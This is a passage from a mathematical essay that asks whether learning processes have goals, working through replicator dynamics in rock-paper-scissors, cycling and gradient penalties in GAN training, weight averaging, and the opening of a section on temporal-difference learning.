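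Zhang and colleagues explain the level loss by proving, under certain conditions on the network and its starting weights, that the average change in loss per step goes to zero. The hard part is showing that the relevant quantities stay bounded. Once that is shown, the result is little evidence about goals, because the average change of any bounded quantity goes to zero, including the temperature of a room with a thermostat. The result also doesn't guarantee that the average loss converges. Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample by the mathematician Jean-Christophe Yoccoz, in which a bounded system's time average never converges, but they leave open whether gradient descent can behave like that.

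Even if time averages exist, they may depend on the starting weights. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) treats this as the normal case and studies the learned function instead, some of whose statistics can be the same from every start. That is plausible, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. The average criterion may thus fail for the weights but hold for the learned function. Noise can also help by removing the dependence on the starting weights. *Global Convergence of Second-order Dynamics in Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) proves that an idealised training process with momentum and noise approaches a unique steady distribution. Weakening the noise can bring the objective at that distribution arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value. Without noise, the process may have several stationary points that are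 not global minima.

A steady distribution alone doesn't distinguish training from shuffling, but changing the step size can. In the ImageNet runs, the loss levelled off and then fell again when Zhang and colleagues cut the step size. They also prove that, once the average loss has stopped changing, a sufficiently small step lowers it, provided that the weights are not all at stationary points. The proof covers only one such step, not where the weights settle afterwards. Still, both results are what one would expect if the process were pursuing the stated loss and its step size were holding it back.

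## Rock-paper-scissors under selection: one rule that settles, cycles or spirals outward

The success of an inherited trait usually depends on which other traits are common, so natural selection changes the fitness that people often say it maximises. In gradient descent, by contrast, the loss function stays fixed while the weights change. Under the same selection rule, a population playing rock-paper-scissors can settle at a point, cycle forever or spiral outwards, depending on how much a win is worth compared with a defeat.

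### The replicator equation and mean fitness

Suppose that the members of a large population meet at random and that each has an inherited strategy. Let x_i be the share of the population with strategy i, and let a_ij be the payoff to strategy i when it meets strategy j. Strategy i then earns f_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j on average, and the population as a whole earns f̄ = Σ_i x_i f_i, its mean fitness. Under the replicator equation,

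dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄),

a share grows when its strategy earns more than the population's average and shrinks when it earns less.

The equation also describes a form of learning. *Preference graphs* (2025) explains that it is the continuous limit of multiplicative weights, a standard method for choosing repeatedly among several actions. The learner gives each action a probability, multiplies it by e^(ηf_i) after each round and rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. If the step size η is small, each round changes the probability x_i by about ηx_i(f_i − f̄).

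Selection does maximise something when the payoffs are symmetric, meaning that a_ij = a_ji, so both parties to a meeting earn the same. For a single gene, this condition says that variant A from the mother and B from the father give the same fitness as B from the mother and A from the father. With symmetric payoffs,

df̄/dt = 2Σ_i f_i · dx_i/dt = 2Σ_i x_i f_i(f_i − f̄) = 2Σ_i x_i(f_i − f̄)²,

which is twice the variance of fitness in the population. Mean fitness therefore rises until all the surviving strategies earn the same, and its negative meets the fixed-function criterion just as a loss does under gradient flow. It can also get stuck. Suppose that two people who both follow convention A earn 1 each, two who both follow B earn 2 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. If 70 per cent of the population starts with A, mean fitness climbs from 0.67 to 1 and stays there, although it would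 be 2 if everyone followed B.

Without symmetry, mean fitness can fall. In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If 90 per cent of the population cooperates at first, selection steadily replaces cooperators with defectors, and mean fitness falls from 2.89 to 1. The process still has an attractor, and the share of cooperators is a Lyapunov function for it. But someone who expected selection to raise mean fitness would not have picked that function in advance.

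Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disc Game Dynamics* that selection is not generally optimisation, because only narrow classes of games have a single function that selection climbs. Some biologists replace the usual fitness landscape with a "seascape" that shifts with the population. A seascape shows which way selection pushes at each moment, but not where the population will end up.

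### Three outcomes from one equation

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win pay a, a loss pay −b and a tie pay nothing. With x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the shares of rock, paper and scissors,

f₁ = ax₃ − bx₂, f₂ = ax₁ − bx₃ and f₃ = ax₂ − bx₁.

The three payoffs add up to a − b. Mean fitness is (a − b)S, where S = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁. Dividing the replicator equation by x_i gives d/dt log x_i = f_i − f̄, so adding up the three strategies gives

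d/dt log(x₁x₂x₃) = (a − b) − 3(a − b)S = (a − b)(1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)).

The last factor equals half the sum of the squared differences between the shares, so it is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise. When the shares are unequal and all three strategies are present, the sign of a − b therefore determines whether the product x₁x₂x₃ rises, falls or stays constant. The product is largest, at 1/27, when each strategy has a third of the population, and it is zero when any strategy is missing.

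- If a is greater than b, the product rises until the shares are equal.
- If a equals b, the product never changes, and the population follows a closed loop around equal shares.
- If a is less than b, the product falls towards zero, and the population spirals out to where one strategy or another is always close to extinction.

The table shows three populations that each start with 60 per cent rock, 20 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Paper spreads first because it beats rock, the most common strategy, and scissors then spreads because it beats paper.

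| Payoffs | Rock at the start | Paper at its first peak | Scissors at its first peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1 | 60% | 52%, at time 2.4 | 46%, at time 4.9 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 60% | 60%, at time 4.0 | 60%, at time 8.0 |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 60% | 72%, at time 3.0 | 85%, at time 6.2 |

With a = 2 and b = 1, all three shares are within half a percentage point of a third by time 25. With a = b = 1, the population returns to its starting point at time 12.0, after each share has ranged between 12.6 and 60 per cent. With a = 1 and b = 2, rock's share reaches 95 per cent at about time 10.5, and later peaks are higher.

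The population that settles has an attractor at equal shares, and minus the logarithm of the product of the three shares is a Lyapunov function for it. Mean fitness is not a Lyapunov function, even with its sign reversed, because it does not always rise. In the run with a = 2 and b = 1, it rises from 0.280 to 0.310 by time 1.5, dips to 0.307 at time 2, and then rises again towards 1/3. Someone who named mean fitness in advance would have picked a quantity that ends at its highest possible value but sometimes falls before it gets there.

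The population that spirals outwards also passes both the Lyapunov criterion and the attractor criterion. Each population can be represented as a point in a triangle whose corners are all rock, all paper and all scissors. The triangle's edge is an attractor whose basin is everything except the centre, and the product of the three strategies' shares, x₁x₂x₃, is a Lyapunov function for it. By these criteria, the population's goal would be to keep at least one strategy close to extinction.

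With a fixed at 1, lowering b from 1.01 to 1 and then to 0.99 would change the goal from the edge to no goal and then to equal shares, even though shares grow by the same rule in all three cases. Reversing time in the settling population and swapping the labels on paper and scissors gives the same equation with a and b exchanged, which describes a population that spirals outwards.

### The average when wins and losses are equal

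When a = b, the loops are neutral cycles. If a push moves the population from 60, 20 and 20 per cent to 50, 25 and 25, each share then ranges between 19.1 and 50 per cent, and a cycle takes 11.3 units of time instead of 12.0. Each share still averages a third over time, which can be proved briefly.

Mean fitness is zero when a = b, so the replicator equation for rock becomes d/dt log x₁ = a(x₃ − x₂). Averaging both sides from time 0 to time T gives

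(log x₁(T) − log x₁(0))/T = a(average of x₃ − average of x₂).

Let P be the constant product of the shares. Since x₂x₃ is at most a quarter, x₁ is at least 4P, so its logarithm stays bounded. The left-hand side therefore goes to zero as T grows, so scissors and paper have the same long-run average. The same argument applies to the other two strategies, and since the shares add up to one, each average is a third. In the run above, the averages of paper and scissors differ by less than 0.016 after 100 units of time.

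The strategies don't have to be symmetric. If the rock-scissors pairing has twice the stakes of the others, the average is one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. That mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by switching strategy while everyone else keeps to theirs.

### Recurrence in larger games

Similar behaviour can occur when learners with opposed interests adapt to each other in continuous time. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, study two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, then chooses the mixture of actions with the highest average total after subtracting a penalty, which is usually larger for mixtures that rely on a few actions. One choice of penalty gives the replicator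 equation. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

The proof describes a state by the differences between each player's running totals. In these coordinates, a region of starting points changes shape as it moves but keeps its volume, because an action's payoff depends only on the other player's mixture. The region therefore can't shrink onto an attractor. A second quantity, corresponding to the product in rock-paper-scissors, stays constant along each path and prevents the differences from growing without limit. Henri Poincaré proved that when motion preserves volume and stays within bounds, almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point.

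This theorem doesn't cover the single population above, as Boone and Piliouras (2019) point out in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*. A single population corresponds to two players who always use identical mixtures, and such pairs are so rare that a theorem about almost every path could be false for all of them. Boone and Piliouras prove recurrence for zero-sum games within one population, provided that an equilibrium uses every strategy. With three strategies, every path that starts with all of them present is exactly periodic, unless it starts at the equilibrium.

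Boone and Piliouras also add a fourth strategy, fork, that loses 10 to each of the others. Fork dies out whenever the starting population includes another strategy. If all four strategies start at a quarter each, the other three settle at a third each. If rock starts at 3/16, paper at 5/16, and scissors and fork at a quarter each, the population ends up on a cycle. In both cases, fork's share is a Lyapunov function for the set of populations without fork, so an observer could say that selection has the goal of removing fork. But this function doesn't distinguish the population that settles from the one that cycles.

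*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) extends recurrence to a class of games in which any number of players have conflicting interests. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues extend it to populations whose traits vary continuously, such as body size. Their conclusion about goals is that no continuous function can keep rising along a path that keeps returning arbitrarily close to its start, because the function would also have to return close to its starting value. The function also cannot rise in the looser sense that its dips become steadily shallower.

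A discontinuous function can keep rising along a path that never exactly repeats itself. For example, it could measure the time elapsed since a chosen starting point on each path. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues reject such functions because arbitrarily small changes in the population could alter their values enormously. That is a good reason not to interpret them as goals, and it resembles the objection to using the remaining search time as a Lyapunov function for Ashby's homeostat.

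The population is always shifting, though, towards the strategies that do well against its current mixture. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe the process as "constantly learning but to never learn". Local improvements on a fixed loss add up to a lower loss, but here they take the population around in a loop.

### How fragile the cycles are

Recurrence depends on both exactly balanced payoffs and continuous time. Suppose a learner applies multiplicative weights in separate rounds with a = b. Each round divides the product x₁x₂x₃ by Z³, where Z = Σ_j x_j e^(ηf_j). The average payoff is zero and the exponential function curves upwards, so Z is greater than 1 unless all three payoffs are equal. The product therefore falls in every round, and the learner spirals outwards. With η = 0.1, the first round from 60, 20 and 20 per cent cuts the product by only 0.1 per cent.

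Noise has a similar effect. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) proves that even a little noise makes the formerly constant quantity grow without limit on average, so play drifts towards the edge. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) contrasts this with strongly monotone games, which include some models of competing firms. In those games, learning converges to the equilibrium without noise and stays mostly in a region around it with noise. So when there is noise, it is still possible to tell roughly where play is heading in a game with an attractor, but neutral cycles do not survive.

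Other cycles do attract. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, draw a game as a graph with a node for every combination of the players' actions. An arrow marks each change of action that leaves the player making it at least as well off. A closed loop with no arrow leading out of it is an attractor of the replicator equation, whatever the sizes of the gains. The paper also gives an efficient test of whether play can follow a given cycle stably. A cycle passes the test under the replicator equation exactly when it passes under best-response dynamics, in which players move towards whatever does best against the current mixture.

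### Averages that never converge

When a is less than b, the time averages also fail to converge. Gaunersdorfer (1991) shows in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors* that they spiral towards the boundary of a smaller triangle and go around it forever. The population stays near one corner, moves quickly to the next and stays there longer.

The growth rates near the corners explain why. While nearly everyone plays rock, scissors shrinks at rate b. If this lasts for a time t, scissors falls to about e^(−bt) of its earlier share. Paper then takes over, and scissors grows at rate a, so it needs a time of about bt/a to recover. Each stay near a corner is therefore about b/a times as long as the one before.

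With a = 1 and b = 2, each stay is eventually about twice as long as the one before. When a long stay near rock ends, it makes up about half of all the time so far, and rock's time average is close to 4/7. That average falls to 2/7 by the end of the next stay, near paper, and to 1/7 by the end of the stay near scissors. The proof for a = b does not apply here because the logarithms of the shares are no longer bounded.

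Gaunersdorfer points out that the population in the model never loses a strategy, but a real one would. After a chance extinction, the population ends up at one of the corners, and nobody can predict which.

Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007) explain why, in many games, long-run averages under the replicator equation behave like the paths of best-response dynamics. In rock-paper-scissors with a less than b, those paths approach a triangle, so the average also cycles. That cycle would be an odd goal to attribute to the population, which spends nearly all its time close to the corners of the larger triangle.

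### Does the average show a goal?

Averages look most promising as a criterion when a = b. The path has no attractor, but its average identifies an equilibrium that depends on the payoffs, and a push that permanently changes the cycle leaves that average unchanged. This is a weak form of persistence, since every starting point with all three strategies present gives the same average.

The average mixture is also guaranteed to match the equilibrium only if the payoffs stay fixed. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) let the payoffs change on a repeating schedule while the equilibrium stays the same. Paths still return close to where they started, but the average mixture can miss the equilibrium. Suppose a = b = 1, and winning and losing are swapped after every unit of time. A population that starts at 60 per cent rock, 20 per cent paper and 20 per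 cent scissors moves along its loop for one unit and then retraces its steps, so rock's long-run average is about 58 per cent, even though the equilibrium is always equal shares. Fiez and colleagues prove that in two-player games the average payoffs still converge to the players' equilibrium payoffs, averaged over the schedule.

Even in an unchanging game, the population may never be at its average. On the loop that starts at 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the product of the three shares stays at 0.024, so the population never reaches equal shares, where the product would be 0.037. An engineer who trains a program by self-play can compute the average afterwards and use it as the finished strategy. Any purpose the averaged program serves comes from the engineer. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues note that the average can't be used this way for a natural population, because an average over a long history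 doesn't describe the population at any particular time.

A frictionless pendulum also passes the test, because its average position is its lowest point however wide it swings (as long as it doesn't go over the top). Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare a frictionless mass on a spring with two players who learn by following the gradients of their payoffs, and in this case the resemblance is exact. The players play matching pennies, in which each shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Their probabilities circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, just as the mass's position and momentum circle the point of rest at constant energy. A criterion based only on averages of the motion therefore can't distinguish the two systems.

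But unlike the mass, the players have goals. Each is trying to win, and the average is only the point where their efforts balance. There, both players choose at random and win half the time, which is not what either wants. The average can therefore be a useful prediction about the pair without being a goal of either player or of the two together.

### Regret measures payoffs, not states

Learning theory often judges a process by its average regret. This is what the best single action would have earned over the whole period, minus what the learner actually earned, divided by the length of the period. For the replicator equation, the growth of each share limits the regret. Averaging d/dt log x_i = f_i − f̄ from time 0 to time T gives

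average of (f_i − f̄) = (log x_i(T) − log x_i(0))/T ≤ log(1/x_i(0))/T,

because no share can exceed one. A strategy that starts at 20 per cent can therefore have beaten the population's average by at most 0.016 per unit of time after 100 units. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove a similar bound for their whole family of learning rules, whatever the other players do.

The argument uses neither a nor b, so average regret vanishes whether the population settles, cycles or spirals outwards. Mertikopoulos and colleagues likewise point out that, for learning in general, an analysis of regret cannot distinguish a system that settles from one that cycles. Low regret means that no fixed strategy would have done much better against the mixtures that occurred, which can be true even if neither those mixtures nor their averages converge.

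A population that never settles can have higher average fitness than one that stays at equal shares. With a = 1 and b = 2, mean fitness at equal shares is −1/3, because in every contest that isn't a tie, the loser loses more than the winner gains. On the outward spiral, the population spends more and more of its time with almost everyone playing the same strategy, so most meetings are ties and the long-run average of mean fitness is zero.

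The average state can also be at equilibrium while regret stays high. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) models drivers who use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as more drivers use it. If there are too many drivers for the size of the learning step, they overreact to yesterday's traffic. The split between the roads then alternates or becomes chaotic, although its time average is exactly the equilibrium.

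With two identical roads, the model becomes unstable when its combined measure of demand and step size reaches 8. At 10, about 85 per cent of the drivers take one road one day and the other the next. Each road still carries half the traffic on average, as it would at equilibrium, but the average journey takes 50 per cent longer than it would at equilibrium. A driver who always took the same road would spend a third less time travelling than the others.

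## Generative adversarial networks: cycling and the penalties that stop it

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other, usually to produce images. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator scores generated and real images, and a high score means an image is probably fake. Both networks learn from one objective, which increases as the discriminator gets better at separating generated images from real ones. Gradient steps change the discriminator's weights to raise the objective and the generator's weights to lower it. This is a zero-sum game like matching pennies, except that the players adjust millions of weights instead of one probability each.

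If both networks are powerful enough, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, where generated images have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator scores every real image at zero. Engineers want training to end there, but it often cycles instead.

### One parameter each

The simplest model gives each network a single number, x for the generator and y for the discriminator, and uses the objective xy. With infinitely small steps,

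dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x.

As before, x² + y² stays constant under these equations, so the pair follows a neutral cycle around the equilibrium at (0, 0). On the circle of radius 1, the objective swings between −0.5 and 0.5 twice per cycle, so neither player's loss is a Lyapunov function.

Steps of finite size make this worse. If both players take a step of size h at the same time, then

next x = x − hy and next y = y + hx,

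and each step multiplies x² + y² by 1 + h². With h = 0.1 that is a factor of 1.01, and the radius grows 1.64 times in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − hxy stays constant instead, and the pair stays on a slightly flattened circle.

### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces a minimal GAN called the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. All the real data equal 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator gives a number z the score ψz. Apart from a constant, the objective is f(ψθ), where f is an increasing function that depends on the type of GAN. If f(t) = t, this is the game above.

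For other choices of f, gradient flow gives

dθ/dt = −f′(ψθ)ψ and dψ/dt = f′(ψθ)θ.

The factor f′ changes the speed of the motion but not its path, so θ² + ψ² is still constant. Suppose the generator's output θ starts at 1 and the discriminator's slope ψ starts at 0. The slope grows, which pushes the output down towards the real data at 0. But the slope is steepest when the output reaches 0, so the output overshoots. The slope then shrinks and reverses, which pushes the output back up towards 0, and it overshoots again.

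Mescheder and colleagues proved that every simultaneous step, whatever its size, takes the Dirac-GAN farther from its equilibrium. When they alternated the steps, it moved in stable cycles.

The example depends on the data occupying a single point. Nagarajan and Kolter had already shown that, under suitable assumptions, ordinary GAN training converges near the equilibrium if real and generated data are spread throughout the space of possible data. Photographs are not spread out like that, because almost every arrangement of pixels looks like static. They probably lie on something like a thin sheet. The objective then doesn't make the discriminator's scores level off in directions away from the sheet, and any remaining slope pushes the generator off it.

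Some well-known remedies fail on the Dirac-GAN. The Wasserstein GAN limits how steep the discriminator's scores can be, and a variant called WGAN-GP pushes their steepness towards one. Neither generally converges when the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps for each generator step, as is usual in practice. Adding random noise to the data makes training converge, as does penalising the discriminator for any slope.

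### A penalty that acts as friction

In the game with objective xy, the penalty subtracts cy²/2 from what the discriminator maximises. The generator's rule stays the same, and the discriminator's becomes

dy/dt = x − cy.

With V = x² + y²,

dV/dt = 2x(−y) + 2y(x − cy) = −2cy².

Substituting v = −y gives the marble's equations, with the generator's parameter as the marble's position and the penalty as friction. Like the marble's energy, V stops falling for an instant whenever y passes through zero, but it keeps falling until the pair is at (0, 0), which attracts every point in the plane.

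Increasing the penalty c speeds convergence only up to c = 2. Below that value, the pair swings around the equilibrium, and the swings shrink roughly like e^(−ct/2). At c = 2 the swinging stops, and with larger penalties the pair approaches the equilibrium ever more slowly. With c = 10 it converges about as slowly as with c = 0.2.

When both players take finite steps at the same time, the penalty also has to overcome the outward spiral. For c below 2, it does so only if c exceeds the step size h. With steps of 0.1, a penalty of 0.05 still lets the pair spiral outwards, and a penalty of exactly 0.1 produces a neutral cycle.

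For larger networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training converges if the penalty applies to the discriminator's slope on real data alone (R1) or on generated data alone (R2). The result is local, meaning that it assumes training starts close enough to the equilibrium. It also assumes small enough steps, a generator that can reproduce the real data exactly, a discriminator that can detect any small departure from that data, and some smoothness conditions. The weights converge to a set of equivalent settings, because many settings produce the same network.

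### Does the penalty supply a goal?

The pair has no attractor when c = 0, but raising c to 0.001 creates one whose basin is the whole plane, although the radius shrinks by only 0.3 per cent per lap. The generator's loss is xy in both cases, and the discriminator's loss changes by only 0.0005y². By the attractor criterion, this penalty gives the joint process a goal it would otherwise lack.

The data and the main losses determine where the equilibrium is, and the penalty determines only whether the generator and discriminator reach it. If the real data move from 0 to 3, the objective becomes (x − 3)y, and the generator settles at 3 with the same penalty as before but circles around 3 without one. It seems more natural to say that the engineer wanted the generator to match the data all along, and that the penalty made training succeed. In the same way, a treatment that steadied the hand of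 Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's patient would not give the patient the goal of drinking.

This argument relies on knowing what the engineer wanted. The centre moves with the data, but that does not by itself show that the pair has a goal, because the centre of a frictionless pendulum's swing also moves with its pivot. The generator's main loss is lower when xy is negative and the discriminator's is lower when xy is positive, so (0, 0) minimises neither.

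Training would converge to the wrong answer if the penalty pulled y towards 1 instead of 0, so that dy/dt = x − c(y − 1). The pair would settle at x = −c and y = 0, with (x + c)² + y² as a Lyapunov function. If the attractor defines the goal, then the goal is a point at distance c from the data.

### Converging without solving the problem

In that example, it was the penalty that moved the attractor. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show that a game can have an attractor that contains no solution at all. One of their examples adds a small term to xy:

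xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), where ε is a small positive number.

The generator's rule is still dx/dt = −y, but now dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³), and therefore

d(x² + y²)/dt = 2ε(y² − y⁴).

The pair moves outwards when y is between −1 and 1 (except at 0) and inwards when y is outside that range. Over a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. The two effects balance when r² = 4/3, so for small ε there is a limit cycle close to a circle of radius 1.15. The only critical point, where both players' gradients are zero, is (0, 0), which is not on the cycle. It repels nearby paths and isn't a solution, since the discriminator can do better by moving y away from 0.

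Without the extra term, extra-gradient avoids cycling. This method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there and uses that gradient for the real step from the original position. In the plain xy game with steps of 0.1, each real step multiplies x² + y² by about 0.99. As the steps get smaller, this inward pull weakens relative to the rest of the motion, but the outward push from a fixed ε does not. With the extra term and small enough steps, extra-gradient therefore ends up near the limit cycle too.

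Hsieh and colleagues study a family of methods that includes simultaneous, alternating and extra-gradient steps. They prove that a method that starts near an attractor with small enough steps converges to it with a probability as close to one as desired, whether or not the attractor contains a solution. They assume a smooth objective with bounded gradients that don't change too abruptly, no persistent outward push far from the origin, and gradient noise that averages to zero and has finite variance. They also assume that the steps shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. In another of their examples, an unstable cycle surrounds a stable solution and repels paths that approach from outside.

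Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study games in which each player's weights pass through a smooth function and only the outputs compete, as in a GAN. Their main results are for continuous time. If each player has two strategies and the only equilibrium mixes them, the weights follow a closed loop from any "safe" start, meaning one where neither player's function is stationary and each player can reach its equilibrium output by following its own function uphill or downhill. For games with more strategies, they prove recurrence for certain functions, including the S-shaped sigmoid, when separate weights control each output.

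From an unsafe start, the weights may settle at a point that is not an equilibrium of the underlying game. In matching pennies, for example, each player should show heads half the time. But if the function that sets the first player's chance of showing heads has a local peak at 40 per cent, and the second's has a local dip at 30 per cent, both players get stuck there when the first gains by showing heads more often and the second by showing heads less often. Flokas and colleagues show that, for some functions, this happens from a set of starting points with positive probability. Such a point meets the attractor criterion, although each player could do better if its function allowed it to move.

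In *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, Letcher (2020) shows that no reasonable algorithm can guarantee convergence in every game. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only at critical points and almost never converges to a strict maximum, where each player could lower its own loss by moving in any direction. Letcher constructs a two-player game with zero-sum interaction and smooth losses that tend to infinity far from the origin. The game's only critical point is a strict maximum, so a reasonable algorithm must either diverge to infinite losses or keep moving forever without converging. Unlike the theorem of Hsieh and colleagues, this result covers constant step sizes and algorithms without noise.

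Letcher also gives a purely zero-sum example, in which the first player minimises

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

and the second maximises it. Under gradient flow,

d(x² + y²)/dt = 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴).

This is positive within a distance of 1 from the origin, except at the origin, and negative beyond a distance of √2. Every path that doesn't start at the origin therefore ends up in the ring between those distances and keeps moving, since the ring contains no critical point. Letcher proves that algorithms like these have no "measure of progress", a continuous function with a lower bound that falls at every step except where the algorithm stands still. That rules out a Lyapunov function for a resting point but not one for the ring. One for the ring is the squared difference between x² + y² and the nearest value from 1 to 2, which falls along every path outside the ring, except at the origin.

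Letcher and Hsieh et al. both leave open whether GANs used in practice have such attractors. Letcher suggests that researchers may have to accept cycles as solutions in some games. This would make sense for players who only have to keep playing, but an engineer who stops training a GAN mid-cycle gets whichever generator exists at that moment.

### Penalties in recent practice

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient penalties to build R3GAN, a simpler GAN. Its loss makes the discriminator compare each generated image with a real one instead of judging it alone. The paper proves that training with this loss does not always converge without a penalty, but that with either the R1 or R2 penalty it converges if it starts near the equilibrium.

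Huang and colleagues trained small networks on images that combine handwritten digits in 1,000 ways. With R1 alone, training soon diverged under both the new loss and the classic one, but with both penalties it was stable. The generator then produced all 1,000 combinations under the new loss and only 693 under the classic one. They explain that early in training the networks are too far from the equilibrium for the local theorem to apply, and a penalty on real images has little effect on the discriminator's slope around generated ones. Proving that an attractor exists therefore doesn't show that training will start inside its basin.

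The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.75, against 3.78 for the widely used StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 and ran its network once per image, while EDM, a diffusion model, scored 2.23 and needed 79 runs per image.

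Most of the improvement came from better networks rather than the new loss. In shorter training runs on the faces, StyleGAN2 without its special features scored 12.46. The new loss reduced this to 11.65, and modern networks then reduced it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to use the modern networks. They did not test R3GAN on ImageNet at higher resolutions or on large text-to-image tasks. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate embryo images, partly because of its stability.

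In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) treat cycling as a control engineering problem. They differentiate the training equations to get equations for acceleration, then add a damping force that opposes the velocity of both players' weights. They prove that near an equilibrium the velocity falls exponentially to zero if the damping is more than twice a bound on the objective's curvature.

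However, the weights can stop moving without reaching the equilibrium. In the xy game, the bound on curvature is 1, so the damping must exceed 2. Consider damping just above 2, without an optional term that couples the players. If the pair starts at (1, 0) with the velocity that gradient flow would give it, it comes to rest near (0.8, 0.4), still about 89 per cent of its original distance from the equilibrium. Luo and colleagues report, though, that in an experiment their method brought the Dirac-GAN to its equilibrium, which is more than the theorem guarantees.

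### Averaging the generator's weights

Engineers can also let the cycling continue, keep a running average of the generator's weights during training, and use the averaged generator at the end. *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) compares a uniform average, which counts all the included steps equally, with an exponential average, which counts older steps progressively less.

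In the xy game, the uniform average converges to the equilibrium. The exponential average keeps circling, but its radius is only about a thousandth of the original if past values fade by 0.1 per cent per unit of time. On real images, however, the exponential average did better. The table gives FID scores for the same type of network on three image collections.

| Images | No averaging | Exponential average | Uniform average |
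|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.84 | 12.56 | 16.59 |
| STL-10 | 22.33 | 19.64 | 26.11 |
| ImageNet | 24.59 | 21.83 | 26.77 |

Yazıcı and colleagues suggest that the weights drift from one region to another during training, and that averaging weights from different regions produces a poor generator. If they are right, the generator is not simply circling a fixed point, and a long-run average of its weights wouldn't reveal the target of training.

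The guarantee for uniform averages applies to objectives that are convex in the generator's weights and concave in the discriminator's. Convexity means that the objective at an average of several settings is never higher than the average of its values at those settings. Against any fixed discriminator, the averaged generator is therefore at least as good as the generators were on average. Neural networks don't have this property. For example, if a network has weights a and b and the loss is (ab − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of 0, but their average, (0, 0), has a loss of 1.

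In the two-strategy games that Flokas and colleagues study, the time average of each player's output converges to its equilibrium value from any safe starting point. Averaging the weights may not produce this average output, because the function from weights to outputs is nonlinear. To get the average output, one would have to save generators throughout training and pick one at random for each sample.

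Averaging also helped when the discriminator had a gradient penalty. In a test with 16 clusters of points, it reduced the distance between generated and real data from 0.036 to 0.025. Yazıcı and colleagues take this as a sign that training with the penalty still cycles, though random noise from small batches could also explain the improvement.

Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, feed the average back into training by penalising the generator for producing images that differ from those of its own running average. In the xy game, let m be the average of x, η the rate at which it updates and α the strength of the pull. Then

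dx/dt = −y − α(x − m), dy/dt = x and dm/dt = η(x − m).

They prove that a linear version of the Dirac-GAN converges for any positive α. A Lyapunov function shows why:

V = x² + y² + (α/η)m², with dV/dt = −2α(x − m)².

V momentarily stops decreasing when x equals m, but x can stay equal to m only at the equilibrium. The pull favours no particular output, since it vanishes wherever the generator matches its average. The slope penalty favours y = 0, so the pull is stronger evidence that a term can create an attractor without specifying a goal.

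The pull usually helped in larger networks, where the proof does not apply. On the face photographs, FID fell from 4.00 to 3.50 for StyleGAN2-ADA and from 3.90 to 3.15 for ProjectedGAN, although training took 50 to 60 per cent longer. FID rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.27, for StyleNAT, which uses a transformer.

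## Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning: updates that follow no gradient

Reinforcement learning uses temporal-difference learners to predict how much reward will follow from each state. A temporal-difference learner computes its target from its own current estimates, so the target moves as the estimates change. In a GAN, by contrast, each network's target moves because the other network changes. Sutton published the first formal results about temporal-difference learners in 1988.

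### Two states and an asymmetric matrix

Suppose that every episode starts in state A, moves to state B and then ends with a reward of 1. The correct prediction is 1 in both states. Let a and b be the learner's estimates. On leaving A, the learner doesn't wait for the reward but moves a towards b, its current estimate for the next state. On leaving B, it moves b towards 1. With small steps, the average motion is

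da/dt = b − a and db/dt = 1 − b.

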